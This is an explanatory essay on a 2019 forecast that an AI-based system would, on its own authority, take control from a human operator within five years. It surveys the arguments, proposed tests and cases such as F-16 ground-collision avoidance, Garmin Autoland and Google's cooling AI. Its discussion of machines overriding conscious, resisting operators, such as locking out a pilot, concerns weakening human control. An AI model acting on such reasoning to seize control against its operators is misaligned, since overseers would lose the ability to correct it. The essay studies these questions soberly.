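# Will AI systems be allowed to take control on their own authority within five years?

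## What was predicted in 2019, and what did it mean?

A person normally switches on an airliner's autopilot or a car's cruise control, and can switch it off again. Researchers who work on human-machine teams also study the reverse, in which the machine judges that the person in charge has become unfit or dangerous and takes control away. A machine is self-authorising if it makes that judgement without human approval at that moment. How soon machines will do this outside the laboratory depends on what engineers can build and on what airlines, armies, regulators and the public will permit.

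In autumn 2019 three American researchers published a bet on this question. *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* appeared in *AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in an issue dated 30 September. dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 40* lists it as a six-page paper by Don Sofge, William Lawless and Ranjeev Mittu. According to the contributors' notes in AI Magazine (2019), Sofge studied teams and swarms of robots at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and Mittu headed a branch there that worked on information management. Lawless, a professor at Paine College in Georgia, had blown the whistle in 1983 on the Department of Energy's handling of military radioactive waste, and he later based part of his argument about machines on the waste sites.

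### The bet and its missing terms

The piece ran in The AI Bookie, a column that printed highlights from an online forum called AI Bets. The forum's founders wanted researchers to make predictions that anyone could judge "clearly and unambiguously" when they came due. They discouraged bets that were too general to evaluate or too specific to one institution or individual. Two Google researchers, Chris Welty and Praveen Paritosh, ran the column with Kurt Bollacker of the Long Now Foundation. According to their *Betting on bets*, by 2021 a would-be bettor needed a statement, a position for or against it and a rationale of up to 500 words, and could then refine the bet with a challenger.

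The column's abstract describes the forum but gives none of the terms of this bet. The exact wording, start date, stake, two sides and rule for deciding the winner are unknown, and the title doesn't give enough information to reconstruct them. The nearest substitute is a sentence from Lawless (2019), *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, published that December. Lawless wrote that his team had bet that "within five years from 2019" an autonomous machine would avert an accident by taking over from a "misbehaving human operator".

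This paraphrase by one of the bettors differs from the title. It adds an accident prevented and an operator at fault, and it omits the words "self-authorizing" and "AI-based". A single event anywhere in the world would seem to be enough to satisfy it, but it is unclear whether a test flight would count, or whether an operator who has fainted is "misbehaving". The deadline is also slightly ambiguous. Five years from publication ended in September 2024, but "within five years from 2019" could extend to the end of that year.

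### Authority, takeover and the loop

An operator is whoever controls a vehicle, weapon, plant or computer system at a given moment. Authority is permission to act, from someone entitled to give it. Ability is the technical capacity to act, and it is easy to have ability without authority. A babysitter, for example, is able to open the family's post but has no authority to. Lawless's case depends on this distinction. In 2019 he maintained that the technology for rescuing an airliner from its own pilot already existed. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (Lawless, 2020) later described his team's proposal to authorise machines to override dysfunctional operators.

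*Meaningful human control* (2021) takes from earlier work an ordering of these quantities, which comes to

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

An agent should have no more authority than it is able to exercise, and nobody should answer for more than they have authority to control. On this account, only people can bear responsibility, so any ability and authority a machine has must trace back to engineers, designers, operators, users or managers. A machine takeover makes the second rule harder to keep, because the captain may still be answerable for the aircraft when he has no authority left over it, unless someone has transferred the responsibility too.

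Self-authorisation can mean that a machine acts within limited authority rather than taking power for itself. Limited authority is permission that is granted in advance, can be revoked, and covers only stated conditions, actions and durations. For example, a household circuit breaker cuts the current without anyone's approval, but the people who designed it and wrote the wiring rules decided beforehand when it may act and what it may do. The machine only has to determine whether the conditions have been met.

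In a takeover, the machine takes control that an operator held or was supposed to hold. A driving instructor does this to a learner by pressing the second brake pedal. Override is a broader term that covers any case where one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces the other's command, even if control otherwise stays where it was.

The rules for passing control can differ depending on who holds it. In the mathematical model in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a person who holds control gives it up only by mutual agreement. When the robot holds control, the outcome depends on P, the cost advantage of putting the person back in charge, and p, the person's propensity to override. The robot keeps control while P is below H/p, where H is a cost term. Between H/p and a further threshold, A/(1 − p), the person takes control without the robot's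 consent, and in the remaining cases the two agree to hand control to the person. If H is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the robot keeps control until P reaches 1.25 with an alert operator (p = 0.8) and until P reaches 5 with a tired or overtrusting one (p = 0.2). The model does not include the event that Lawless and his colleagues predicted, in which the robot takes control from a person who refuses to give it up.

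A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens, as when a banking app asks its customer to confirm a payment. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by default while a person watches and can stop it, as with a direct debit that leaves the account on the due date unless the customer cancels. In 2020, Lawless gave the US Army's self-driving convoys as a military example of a human in the loop, and combat drones that fly beside a piloted F-35 as a "loyal wingman" as an example of a human on the loop. *War Elephants* (2024) describes the person on the loop as "waiting to take over if the AI behaves incorrectly".

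The usefulness of that position depends on how much time there is to act. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) discusses a weapon that picks its own target and leaves a person a very short interval in which to veto the attack. The person has the right to override the weapon but may have no practical chance to do so. In the 2019 bet, the human operator instead acts by default, while the machine watches and can step in. A shortage of time is then an argument for letting the machine intervene, because a computer can act within a half-second that is too short for a person to use.

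In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT had already proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does the work, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9, and at level 10 it decides everything. Phone software updates illustrate three of these levels. Some wait for the owner to tap "install" (level 5), some start in ten minutes unless the owner postpones them (level 6), and some run overnight and leave a notice in the morning (level 7).

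The scale is an awkward fit for the 2019 question because it grades how a person and a computer divide a task, on the assumption that the division lasts for a while. A rescue system would be near level 1 for years, doing nothing, and then move to the top of the scale for a few seconds.

### The argument for a near-term shift

Lawless argued in December 2019 that because people cause most accidents, self-directed machines may save lives on balance. The statistic supports this conclusion less than it appears to. People will make most of the fatal mistakes wherever they hold the controls, and accident records leave out the accidents that alert operators prevented. A machine with the power to take control would prevent some of those mistakes and make others, so judging whether it would save lives overall requires an estimate of both.

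The next argument for machine control was speed. In the issue of AI Magazine that carried the bet, the three bettors and their colleague Laura Hiatt introduced a set of articles on human-machine teams. Their abstract begins with the claim that military situations and self-driving cars require faster information processing than people can manage. Lawless added hypersonic missiles as another example. Speed is a good reason to let machines act in emergencies that last a second or two. It doesn't apply to some of the disasters Lawless had in mind, because those unfolded over minutes and the people who could have stopped them had enough time but no access to the controls.

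Lawless reasoned that a machine could come to the rescue because, once it knows its own part in a task, it also knows what its human teammate is supposed to be doing and can notice when the teammate fails to do it. His example was a train engineer who becomes distracted as the train speeds into a curve. He also argued that machines could have helped in three real accidents. In 2015, when its co-pilot set out to crash it, a Germanwings airliner could have put itself into a safe flying mode until people on the ground took control. In 2001, a US Navy submarine could have cross-checked its captain's order for a rapid ascent, which ended in a collision with a Japanese fishing vessel, the Ehime Maru, and nine deaths. In 2018, an Uber test car could have told its human operator what it had detected before it killed a pedestrian.

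Only the airliner in that list takes control away from anyone. The submarine checks an order, though Lawless doesn't say what happens if the captain insists, and the car passes on a warning. Someone could accept everything he says about the submarine and the car and still oppose letting any machine lock out its operator. In 2020 Lawless nevertheless listed among his team's established results that AI-guided machines can rescue an aeroplane, train or ship from a dysfunctional operator. The support he had offered in December 2019 came from imagining how past accidents would have gone with a better machine, not from a trial.

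By 2022, Lawless could cite a working example in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, a fighter jet that takes control when its pilot loses consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. He argued that similar technology could counter a suicidal airline pilot. He also put the moral case as a question: should we not let the most capable agent save people under threat, even when that agent is a machine? Stopping a suicidal pilot goes much further than the fighter jet example, because the machine would have to decide to disobey clear and competent orders, whereas an unconscious pilot gives none.

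In 2019 Lawless suggested that machine and operator might restrain each other, as rival factions do in James Madison's defence of the US Constitution. As evidence that opposition produces better decisions than agreement, he compared citizens' advisory boards at two nuclear-waste sites. The Department of Energy had cleaned and closed eight tanks of high-level waste at Savannah River, where the board voted by majority, and none at Hanford, where the board sought consensus. The two sites differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for a general law. The boards also had months to argue, whereas a machine and a pilot who disagree about a descent have little time and no neutral audience to settle the matter.

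If all of this is right, takeovers are desirable and perhaps feasible, but it doesn't follow that they will be allowed within five years. As evidence of the pace of change, Lawless noted that controlling one drone took three people in 2016, that one person could oversee eight warehouse robots by 2020, and that proposed rules for autonomous weapons were already out of date. These observations concern ability. The prediction also depended on somebody granting authority, and the papers of these years offer very little on how quickly regulators, airlines or navies would do that.

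### The case against

*When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a body concerned with the risks of advanced technology, discusses the principle that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, in pursuit of goals that people have chosen. In Conn's example, most people let software pick a car's route, but far fewer would let the car pick the destination. The principle rules out authority that nobody granted, but it allows a machine to take control under limited authority that people have given it. For example, an airline and its regulator could choose in advance to delegate one narrow power for use in one kind of emergency. The machine would then be serving their goal of a safe landing if it overrode a pilot who had abandoned that goal.

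The objection that attracted the most attention at the time was a *New York Times* editorial, which Lawless himself reported. The editorial warned that attackers can hack AI systems and that armed forces can lose control of them to an adversary. It also quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who wanted international law to prohibit machines with the power to take lives without human involvement. Guterres's point is about killing, so it doesn't apply to an airliner that levels its own wings. The warning about hacking applies strongly, because if an aircraft can lock out its pilot, anyone who gains access to that function can lock out a sane pilot.

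Many designers also resist the idea, because they believe the person must have final authority. In 2020, Lawless quoted a common saying among them, that people must always come before machines, however elegant the machine. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) shows that the rule was still held after the bet's deadline. The reasoning is that people remain responsible for outcomes even while the automation is in control, so they must always be able to take full control, and automated responses must not override human commands. The rule would have left the Germanwings co-pilot in control of the aircraft. Its defenders are designing for the ordinary case, in which the operator is fit and means well. In that case, a machine that overrules people is a hazard.

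Which consideration should take priority depends on how often each case arises and how well a machine can tell them apart. A takeover is false if the operator was fit and no emergency required it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot intends to crash on one flight in ten million, and that a detector catches every such pilot but raises a false alarm on one flight in a million. The aircraft would make ten false takeovers for every real rescue. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false takeover does. Holding a safe altitude for a few minutes may do little harm, but doing so during an emergency descent that the pilot had good reason to begin may kill people.

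Lawless's account of machine learning makes the detection problem look harder. In 2022 he cited with approval the finding that current machine-learning systems typically cannot identify differences in context, let alone adapt to them. A system would need context to tell whether a steep descent is a crime or a response to a loss of cabin pressure. In 2020, one year into the five-year period, he had gone further and called it a severe weakness that no mathematics existed for designing autonomous human-machine teams or for operating them safely. The same paper quoted officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who said after a simulated dogfight contest that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would be ready to hand over control in combat.

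The bettors' best reply is that a machine needs far less ability to perform a rescue than to be a true teammate. A fixed rule about height and speed can stop an aircraft from hitting the ground without modeling the pilot's state of mind. If so, the forecast could come true through fairly simple machines, and we would learn little from its success about the science of teams that Lawless was trying to found.

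### Was the bet ever judged?

Welty and colleagues reported in 2021 that the AI Bookie column had published three full bets, one of which they described as a bet on autonomous weapons. This was very probably the bet by Sofge, Lawless and Mittu. The other two concerned voice interfaces and the human labelling of data, and dblp lists only two AI Bookie columns for 2019, the one on voice interfaces and the one by Sofge and colleagues. The editors also recalled that the second of the three bets came out of the AAAI's 2018 Spring Symposium, and Lawless regularly organised AAAI symposia. The column by Sofge and colleagues may have dealt with military cases more than its title suggests, or the description of it as a bet on autonomous weapons may just be loose.

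Their essay describes each full bet as the work of people who disagreed with one another and set out to state that disagreement clearly. Lawless, however, wrote of a bet that "our research team" had made, as if all three were on the same side. It is unclear who bet against them, if anyone did.

The method of judgement that the editors had by then drawn from their early bets is more troubling. They proposed to estimate the research community's opinion by counting what proportion of papers at major AI conferences supported each side. That is a sensible approximation for a question such as whether machine learning will outgrow human labelling, but a poor one for whether a certain kind of event has happened, because one well-documented accident report could settle the matter even if the conference papers supported the other side. Whether this method applied to the 2019 bet is, again, unknown.

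The 2021 essay contains no verdict, and a final one was hardly possible with three years left unless the event had already happened. It reports that the editors met with "nearly universal silence" when they asked researchers for bets. In July 2026, well after the deadline on any reading, AAAI's online listing for the column held only that essay and the bet on human labelling. Neither contains a verdict on the 2019 forecast, and no formal judgement by the editors or the bettors has been found elsewhere.

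## What would count as the threshold being reached?

The terms of the 2019 bet are missing, so anyone judging the forecast has to define success. A workable definition has five conditions: the system is AI-based; it takes over control that an operator held or was supposed to hold; it decides for itself when to do so; someone entitled to grant it that authority did so in advance; and it does all this in the routine use it was built for.

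Three of these five tests come from the title of *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?*. The other two, advance authority and ordinary service, come from the wider question of what people will allow. If the bet's exact wording were found, it would decide who won, and the verdict might differ. In Lawless's paraphrase, a machine has to avert an accident by taking over from a misbehaving operator. A rescue on a test flight might meet that condition but fail the test of ordinary service. An unnecessary takeover would avert no accident, but it would pass all five tests if someone had authorised the machine to judge when to take over.

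Each test has a lenient and a strict reading.

| Test | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-based | Any software that senses a situation and acts on it, including rules written by engineers | A learned system makes the judgement that triggers the takeover |
| 2. Takeover | The operator is incapacitated, or can cancel the takeover | The operator is awake and resisting, and cannot cancel in the time available |
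| 3. Self-authorisation | A measurement crosses a limit that people set | The machine has to interpret a situation that no single measurement settles |
| 4. Advance authority | The maker enabled the function and no rule forbids it | A regulator, commander or employer approved this power, with stated conditions and a way to revoke it |
| 5. Ordinary service | The intended users rely on it for real work, even under a "pilot" or "beta" label | Use is routine and open-ended, no developer's staff stand by to rescue it, and at least one real takeover is on record |

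### Written rules or trained models

Any line between AI and ordinary automation will divide a continuous development, because machines took over human functions gradually. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a history of automatic control that runs from linear feedback loops, through controllers that adapt, to mixtures of written rules, neural networks and other methods that recognise patterns and learn.

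The usual vocabulary doesn't help much in defining the threshold. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, writers often use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn, but many real machines fall in between. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, go further and argue that the distinction between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, since all these machines run algorithms. They point out that a pilot sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission, although the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases.

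The strict reading counts only learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because how a system came by its behaviour is easier to check than how autonomous it seems. A system needn't still be learning when it acts, so a model that its makers froze before installing it still counts under the strict reading. One person interviewed about self-driving cars for *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) insisted that no vehicle learns, since the car records data, its makers train the software elsewhere, and the car then runs what they have installed.

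Systems that combine learned parts with written rules are harder to classify. Suppose trained camera software recognises a slumped driver, and a written rule then stops the car after ten seconds. Suppose also that a written rule about height and speed triggers a recovery in an aircraft, and a neural network then flies the recovery. Only the car meets the strict reading, because its learned part judges that the person has to lose control. This seems right, because the forecast concerned a machine's judgement about when to step in, and a machine can fly well even if a simple altitude rule triggered the takeover.

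### Whose control, and can they take it back?

A driver who switches on a car's automation has handed over control, so the machine has not taken it. If a driver falls asleep at the wheel and the machine steps in, it does take over, because the driver was still supposed to be in control. The lenient reading of the threshold counts cases like this, where the operator is incapacitated and the machine overrules nobody. The strict reading requires the machine to overrule an operator who is awake and trying to do something different.

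Whether the operator can cancel the takeover matters as much as his condition. A takeover that ends when the pilot moves the stick can still save a pilot who has fainted, and it returns the aircraft to a distracted pilot as soon as he notices. It would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, Lawless's most dramatic example, because he would have cancelled it. To stop him, the machine would have had to meet both halves of the strict reading: it would have had to take control from a conscious pilot and keep it even if he tried to cancel.

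An AI system could reach the threshold even if it has an off switch. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for people who work in medical product regulation, sorts medical AI by how much control the user has. Under direct control, the system does a task and waits for the user. Under supervisory control, it acts by itself and the user can intervene. Under no control, the user cannot intervene "in a timely fashion", so this category can include a device with a working off switch.

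How much time is enough is debatable. *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving people at least five seconds to review lethal decisions that are not urgent. The figure is based partly on studies of drivers resuming control from automated cars. The proposal is about weapons, and requiring five seconds' notice would make no sense for a car that has one second to brake. But the limits of human reaction apply to vehicles too, so a takeover that leaves the operator half a second to object should count as one the operator cannot cancel.

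### Judging the moment, and permission to judge it

Many machines act when a reading crosses a limit. Lyons and colleagues describe one type, adaptive automation, that comes close to the 2019 forecast. It responds to a change in a person's state, such as physiological signs of high workload. A designer sets the threshold and the response, and gives the tool authority to detect the change and act, but the tool has no authority to decide the contexts or conditions in which it operates. Lyons and colleagues therefore class it as automation. They reserve the term "autonomy" for systems that have some authority to direct their own actions and can cope with situations they were not designed for.

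Self-authorisation should not require the machine to choose its own conditions for taking control. People who grant a machine limited authority set those conditions themselves, so no system could both receive that authority and meet such a requirement.

Under a better strict reading, people still set the conditions, and the test is how much interpretation the machine needs to apply them. "Below 500 feet and descending" needs almost none. For "the pilot is no longer fit to fly", the machine has to draw an inference from silence, posture, odd control movements and the state of the aircraft, and two competent doctors might disagree. A machine with authority to act on the pilot's fitness has real discretion, even though people wrote the condition.

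Some cases don't meet the threshold on either reading. If a passenger presses an emergency button or a controller on the ground sends a command, and the aircraft then lands itself, a person has decided when it should take control. Lawless's Germanwings proposal is a mixed case, because the aircraft itself would decide only on the first step, switching into the safe mode.

In the 2018 Uber accident, the test car's software correctly determined that emergency braking was needed but lacked the authority to brake. Lawless reports that the car detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, six seconds before it hit her. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, cites the accident investigators' preliminary finding that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled that function to reduce "erratic vehicle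 behavior", since a car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there endangers the traffic behind it. Even with the braking enabled, this would have been a poor example of a takeover, because the computer was already driving and the woman in the driver's seat was there to supervise a trial.

Depending on the setting, the person or body entitled to grant the authority may be a regulator, a commander, an employer or the operator. For an AI agent, the grant may be only a permission setting that the user once chose. Often nobody has decided explicitly. Tennant and Stilgoe observed in early 2021 that the United States had few formal rules on the development of self-driving cars, which left a good deal to the companies. On a lenient reading, it is enough that a maker decides to enable a function that no rule forbids. On a strict reading, a responsible body must have considered this particular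 power and be able to take it back. A machine that seizes control without anyone's permission meets neither standard, because that is evidence about ability and security, not about what people are willing to allow.

### A circuit breaker, an insulin pump and a data centre

A household circuit breaker, which has limited authority to cut the current, meets several of these tests. Millions of homes rely on one, and most breakers trip even when somebody holds the switch in the "on" position, so the householder can't cancel. But the common type fails the AI test on any reading, because it contains no software, only a metal strip that bends as it heats and a magnet that responds to a surge. It also doesn't take control of the house, since it overrides only the choice to keep the current flowing and leaves the rest to the householder. Machines that act by themselves and can't be overruled are therefore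 old, so anything new in the forecast must come from the AI and from how much control the machine takes.

A closed-loop insulin pump is harder to dismiss. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin without the wearer approving each change. Regulators clear these pumps, doctors prescribe them and people wear them day and night, so they meet the strict readings of advance authority and of everyday use. The algorithm is typically a control formula written by engineers, sometimes adjusted to the wearer's past doses, which is enough for the lenient reading of "AI-based".

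The insulin pump fails the takeover test. By day the wearer has delegated the dosing and can take it back. The nearest thing to a takeover comes at night, when glucose falls and the pump cuts off insulin while the wearer sleeps. Even then the wearer doesn't count as an incapacitated operator, because a person asleep in bed isn't supposed to be managing a dose, whereas a person asleep at the wheel is supposed to be driving. Doctors were also prescribing such pumps before autumn 2019, so counting them would mean the threshold had been reached before the forecast was made.

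Google's data centres are the best documented case of an organisation that stopped requiring people to approve each action of a learned system. Cooling servers takes a great deal of energy. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the system cut cooling energy by around 40 percent, the same figure as in the headline of DeepMind's own announcement.

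In August 2018 the company announced that the software now acted directly, without waiting for operators to approve its recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traces the change to the operators themselves. They had complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and had asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

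Every five minutes, the new system takes a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors and feeds it to neural networks, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. It selects the combination that should use the least energy among those that satisfy a set of safety constraints. It then sends the instructions from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system checks them and carries them out.

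Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. Every chosen action has to pass two checks, one against constraints the operators defined and one against the local system's own. The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor watches for breaches of the constraints. If a breach occurs, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Conventional on-site rules serve as a backup. A human command overrides any action by the AI, and operators can exit AI control at any time.

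The savings grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent over nine months, measured as energy per unit of cooling against the record from before AI control. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Direct control saved less than the 40 percent claimed for recommendations. Gamble and Gao explain that they kept the software within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety and reliability. The two percentages may also use different baselines, so the difference between them can't be taken as the value of human approval. All of these figures are the company's own.

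The cooling system meets the strict reading of "AI-based", and its authority was explicit, bounded and revocable. It has wide discretion, since it makes a round of decisions every five minutes, or 288 a day, and nobody approves them one by one. But the operators, not the software, decided that it should be in charge, so the case is a handover and fails the tests of takeover and self-authorisation. The only transfer of control the system makes by its own judgement is to give control up when it detects a breach.

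The case has some value as evidence because it shows that an organisation will stop approving each act when approval is a chore and leaving AI control is easy. It is doubtful how far this applies to aircraft, because an airliner has no fallback as harmless as that of a data centre, which may waste some electricity for an afternoon when it returns to its old rules.

### When does a trial end?

Google's cooling software had been in direct control for only months when the company made its announcement. It was in ordinary use in the sense that it was cooling real servers behind services such as Search and Gmail. But it was also collecting data that would improve it, and its makers planned to widen its limits as the technology matured. Developers of learned systems often work this way, so many of their products will never qualify as "non-experimental" if the term means that the makers have finished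 finding out how the system behaves.

Some events are easy to exclude because they were demonstrations. In 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 flew the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, through an hour of mock combat against a jet with a human pilot, at more than 550 miles an hour and within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft (Fortune, 2024). The flight was impressive evidence of ability, but no air force was relying on the aircraft to do a job.

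Other cases lie in between, like Waymo's driverless robotaxis in early 2021, which carried a small set of users in one suburb of Phoenix with the help of a large support staff. A company's label is a poor guide in these cases. Many thousands of people can depend for years on a release that is called a "beta", perhaps for legal reasons, and a launched "service" can have an engineer watching every trip. Better guides are whether users would keep using the system if nobody were collecting data from it, whether the permission lapses on a fixed date, and whether the developer's staff have to stand by to rescue it.

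Staged roll-outs also make it harder to judge a forecast that has a deadline. Suppose a carmaker gave a takeover function to 200 selected customers in August 2024 and the same function to all its customers the following spring. A forecast with a September 2024 deadline would come true on the lenient reading, which counts the limited release, but would fail by a few months on the strict reading, which requires a general release.

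A system designed to rescue unconscious pilots might be installed in a fleet for ten years before anyone needs it. Under the lenient reading, the threshold is reached when authorities approve the system for routine use, because they have then allowed it to take control. The bettors predicted that a machine would actually take control, so the strict reading requires a recorded takeover.

### Is machine autonomy only human action moved earlier?

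One objection would make the self-authorisation test impossible to pass. David Mindell, a historian of technology, argues that full autonomy is a myth and that what goes by that name is "human action removed in time". Tennant and Stilgoe cite him with approval and add that it reportedly takes 168 people to keep an "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. On this view, the machine decides nothing when it takes over, because engineers decided what it would do in such a case, perhaps years before, and certifiers and managers agreed.

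A US delegation to international talks on automated weapons used a similar argument to defend them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes the delegation, which argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgement, if any, and that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) notes that "meaningful human control" might mean only that a person starts the launch, or that a person monitors the weapon until impact and can perhaps abort. It suggests that people under the pressure of combat may be poorly suited to such decisions, and emphasises certification before use. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) starts from the claim that human control is always possible, and asks what form it can take and how anyone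 can be assured of it.

A committee that spends a year on the conditions for a takeover may well exercise more judgement than a tired supervisor with two seconds to decide whether to press a button, but they do different jobs. The supervisor approves or refuses a particular act on the facts of the case, while the committee approves a class of acts, most of which lie in the future, and cannot refuse the one that turns out to be a mistake. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's observation that trusting a process or a system is not the same as exercising meaningful control over it.

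The objection is stronger the better the people who granted the authority could foresee its use. It succeeds almost completely for the circuit breaker, because the designer knew what current would trip it and the breaker only carries out that decision when the current reaches that level. It succeeds much less well for the cooling software. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, called it "amazing" to see the system learn to exploit winter conditions and produce colder water than usual, which saved energy. The staff had set the limits the system worked within, but the result surprised them, so it would be strange to say that they had made the decision in advance.

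Mindell's argument therefore counts mainly against the lenient reading of self-authorisation, under which a machine need only compare a number with a limit. When the condition needs interpretation, the machine must still assess whether it has been met, and can get that wrong. Suppose a regulator approves a system that may lock out an unfit pilot, and six years later it locks out a healthy one during a justified emergency descent. The regulator decided that unfit pilots should lose control, and may be answerable for trusting the detector, but no human ever decided that this pilot was unfit.

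## Have machines taken control from pilots in ordinary flying?

Machines have taken control from pilots in ordinary flying, but only in a few kinds of emergency, and they first did so before the 2019 forecast. Since 2014, software in US Air Force F-16s has taken control when the jet was about to hit the ground. Since 2020, some small aircraft have been able to land themselves when the pilot stops responding. Airbus airliners have blocked certain commands from conscious pilots since 1988. In 2018 and 2019, software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down as pilots tried to raise it, in two crashes that killed 346 people. No airliner in service appears able to stop a pilot who is determined to crash, the most dramatic case Lawless described.

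### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot faints because a hard turn drains blood from the brain, loses track of which way is up, or focuses on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

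Throughout the flight, the software takes the jet's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment and predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. As long as the recovery would clear the ground by a set margin, the software does not intervene. When the clearance is about to fall below that margin, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at 5 g, which makes everyone aboard feel five times their usual weight. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

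The height that a recovery uses up is roughly

h = v t sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)),

where v is the jet's speed, γ the angle of its dive, t the time it takes to roll level, n the pull in multiples of gravity and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The first term is the height lost in the roll and the second is the height lost in the pull-up. For example, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second, with one second needed for the roll, loses 177 metres in the roll and 467 in the pull-up. The software could therefore wait until the jet was about 644 metres above flat ground and 3.6 seconds from impact. The real system uses a more detailed model of the aircraft and adds a safety margin.

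The system is designed to trigger late because fighter pilots dive at the ground and skim ridges as part of the job, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The engineers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing the crash third. Waiting also avoids the problem that makes other takeovers so hard, which is detecting whether the pilot has fainted, is looking at the wrong thing or believes he is climbing. By the time the system acts, any fit pilot who understood the situation would already have pulled up.

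In one rescue, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and his F-16 fell towards the ground. The software rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself. *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes the pilot's later visit to the squadron that had tested the system.

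Lockheed lists an override function that lets the pilot cancel the manoeuvre. On the F-16, it is a paddle switch on the control stick. According to Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 version first warns the pilot to act, takes temporary control if there is no response and then returns it.

The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014. The first F-35s received it in July 2019, and Lockheed Martin (2019) said the original plan had been for about 2026. The Navy is set to install it on the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

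The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's own highest count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system. Lockheed counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated. An earlier article by the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots and discussed a national commission's report from December 2020, so the total was still rising after that. These figures count only successful rescues, not the times the software pulled up a jet whose pilot didn't need help, so they can't settle whether its benefits outweigh its mistakes. The Air Force keeps extending the system to more aircraft, which suggests that such mistakes are tolerable.

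Auto GCAS had been in service for five years when Sofge, Lawless and Mittu published their bet. If the bet was only about a machine saving a pilot who had lost consciousness, it had already come true. They presumably meant something harder, or a civilian case, but the surviving descriptions of the bet include neither condition.

### How Autoland infers that a pilot is incapacitated

In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots stopped answering air traffic controllers, and the jet flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this accident directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system that flies an aircraft to an airport and lands it.

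Autoland can start by itself, or anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button. Only the automatic start could count as the system taking control on its own authority. To trigger it, Garmin's avionics monitor the pilot's activity, the aircraft's attitude and the cabin pressure, according to *Emergency Autoland*, a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

King Air Magazine described in October 2023 how the activity check works on the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop. If nobody touches any of the Garmin controls for 20 minutes, a message appears on the display. After another minute the message turns amber and a chime sounds. After 30 more seconds it turns red, and Autoland begins. A pilot who died just after pressing a button would therefore remain nominally in control for 21 and a half minutes, in which a King Air cruising at 280 knots covers about 100 nautical miles. The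 long delay makes sense because a healthy pilot on a quiet flight may not need to touch the controls for a long time.

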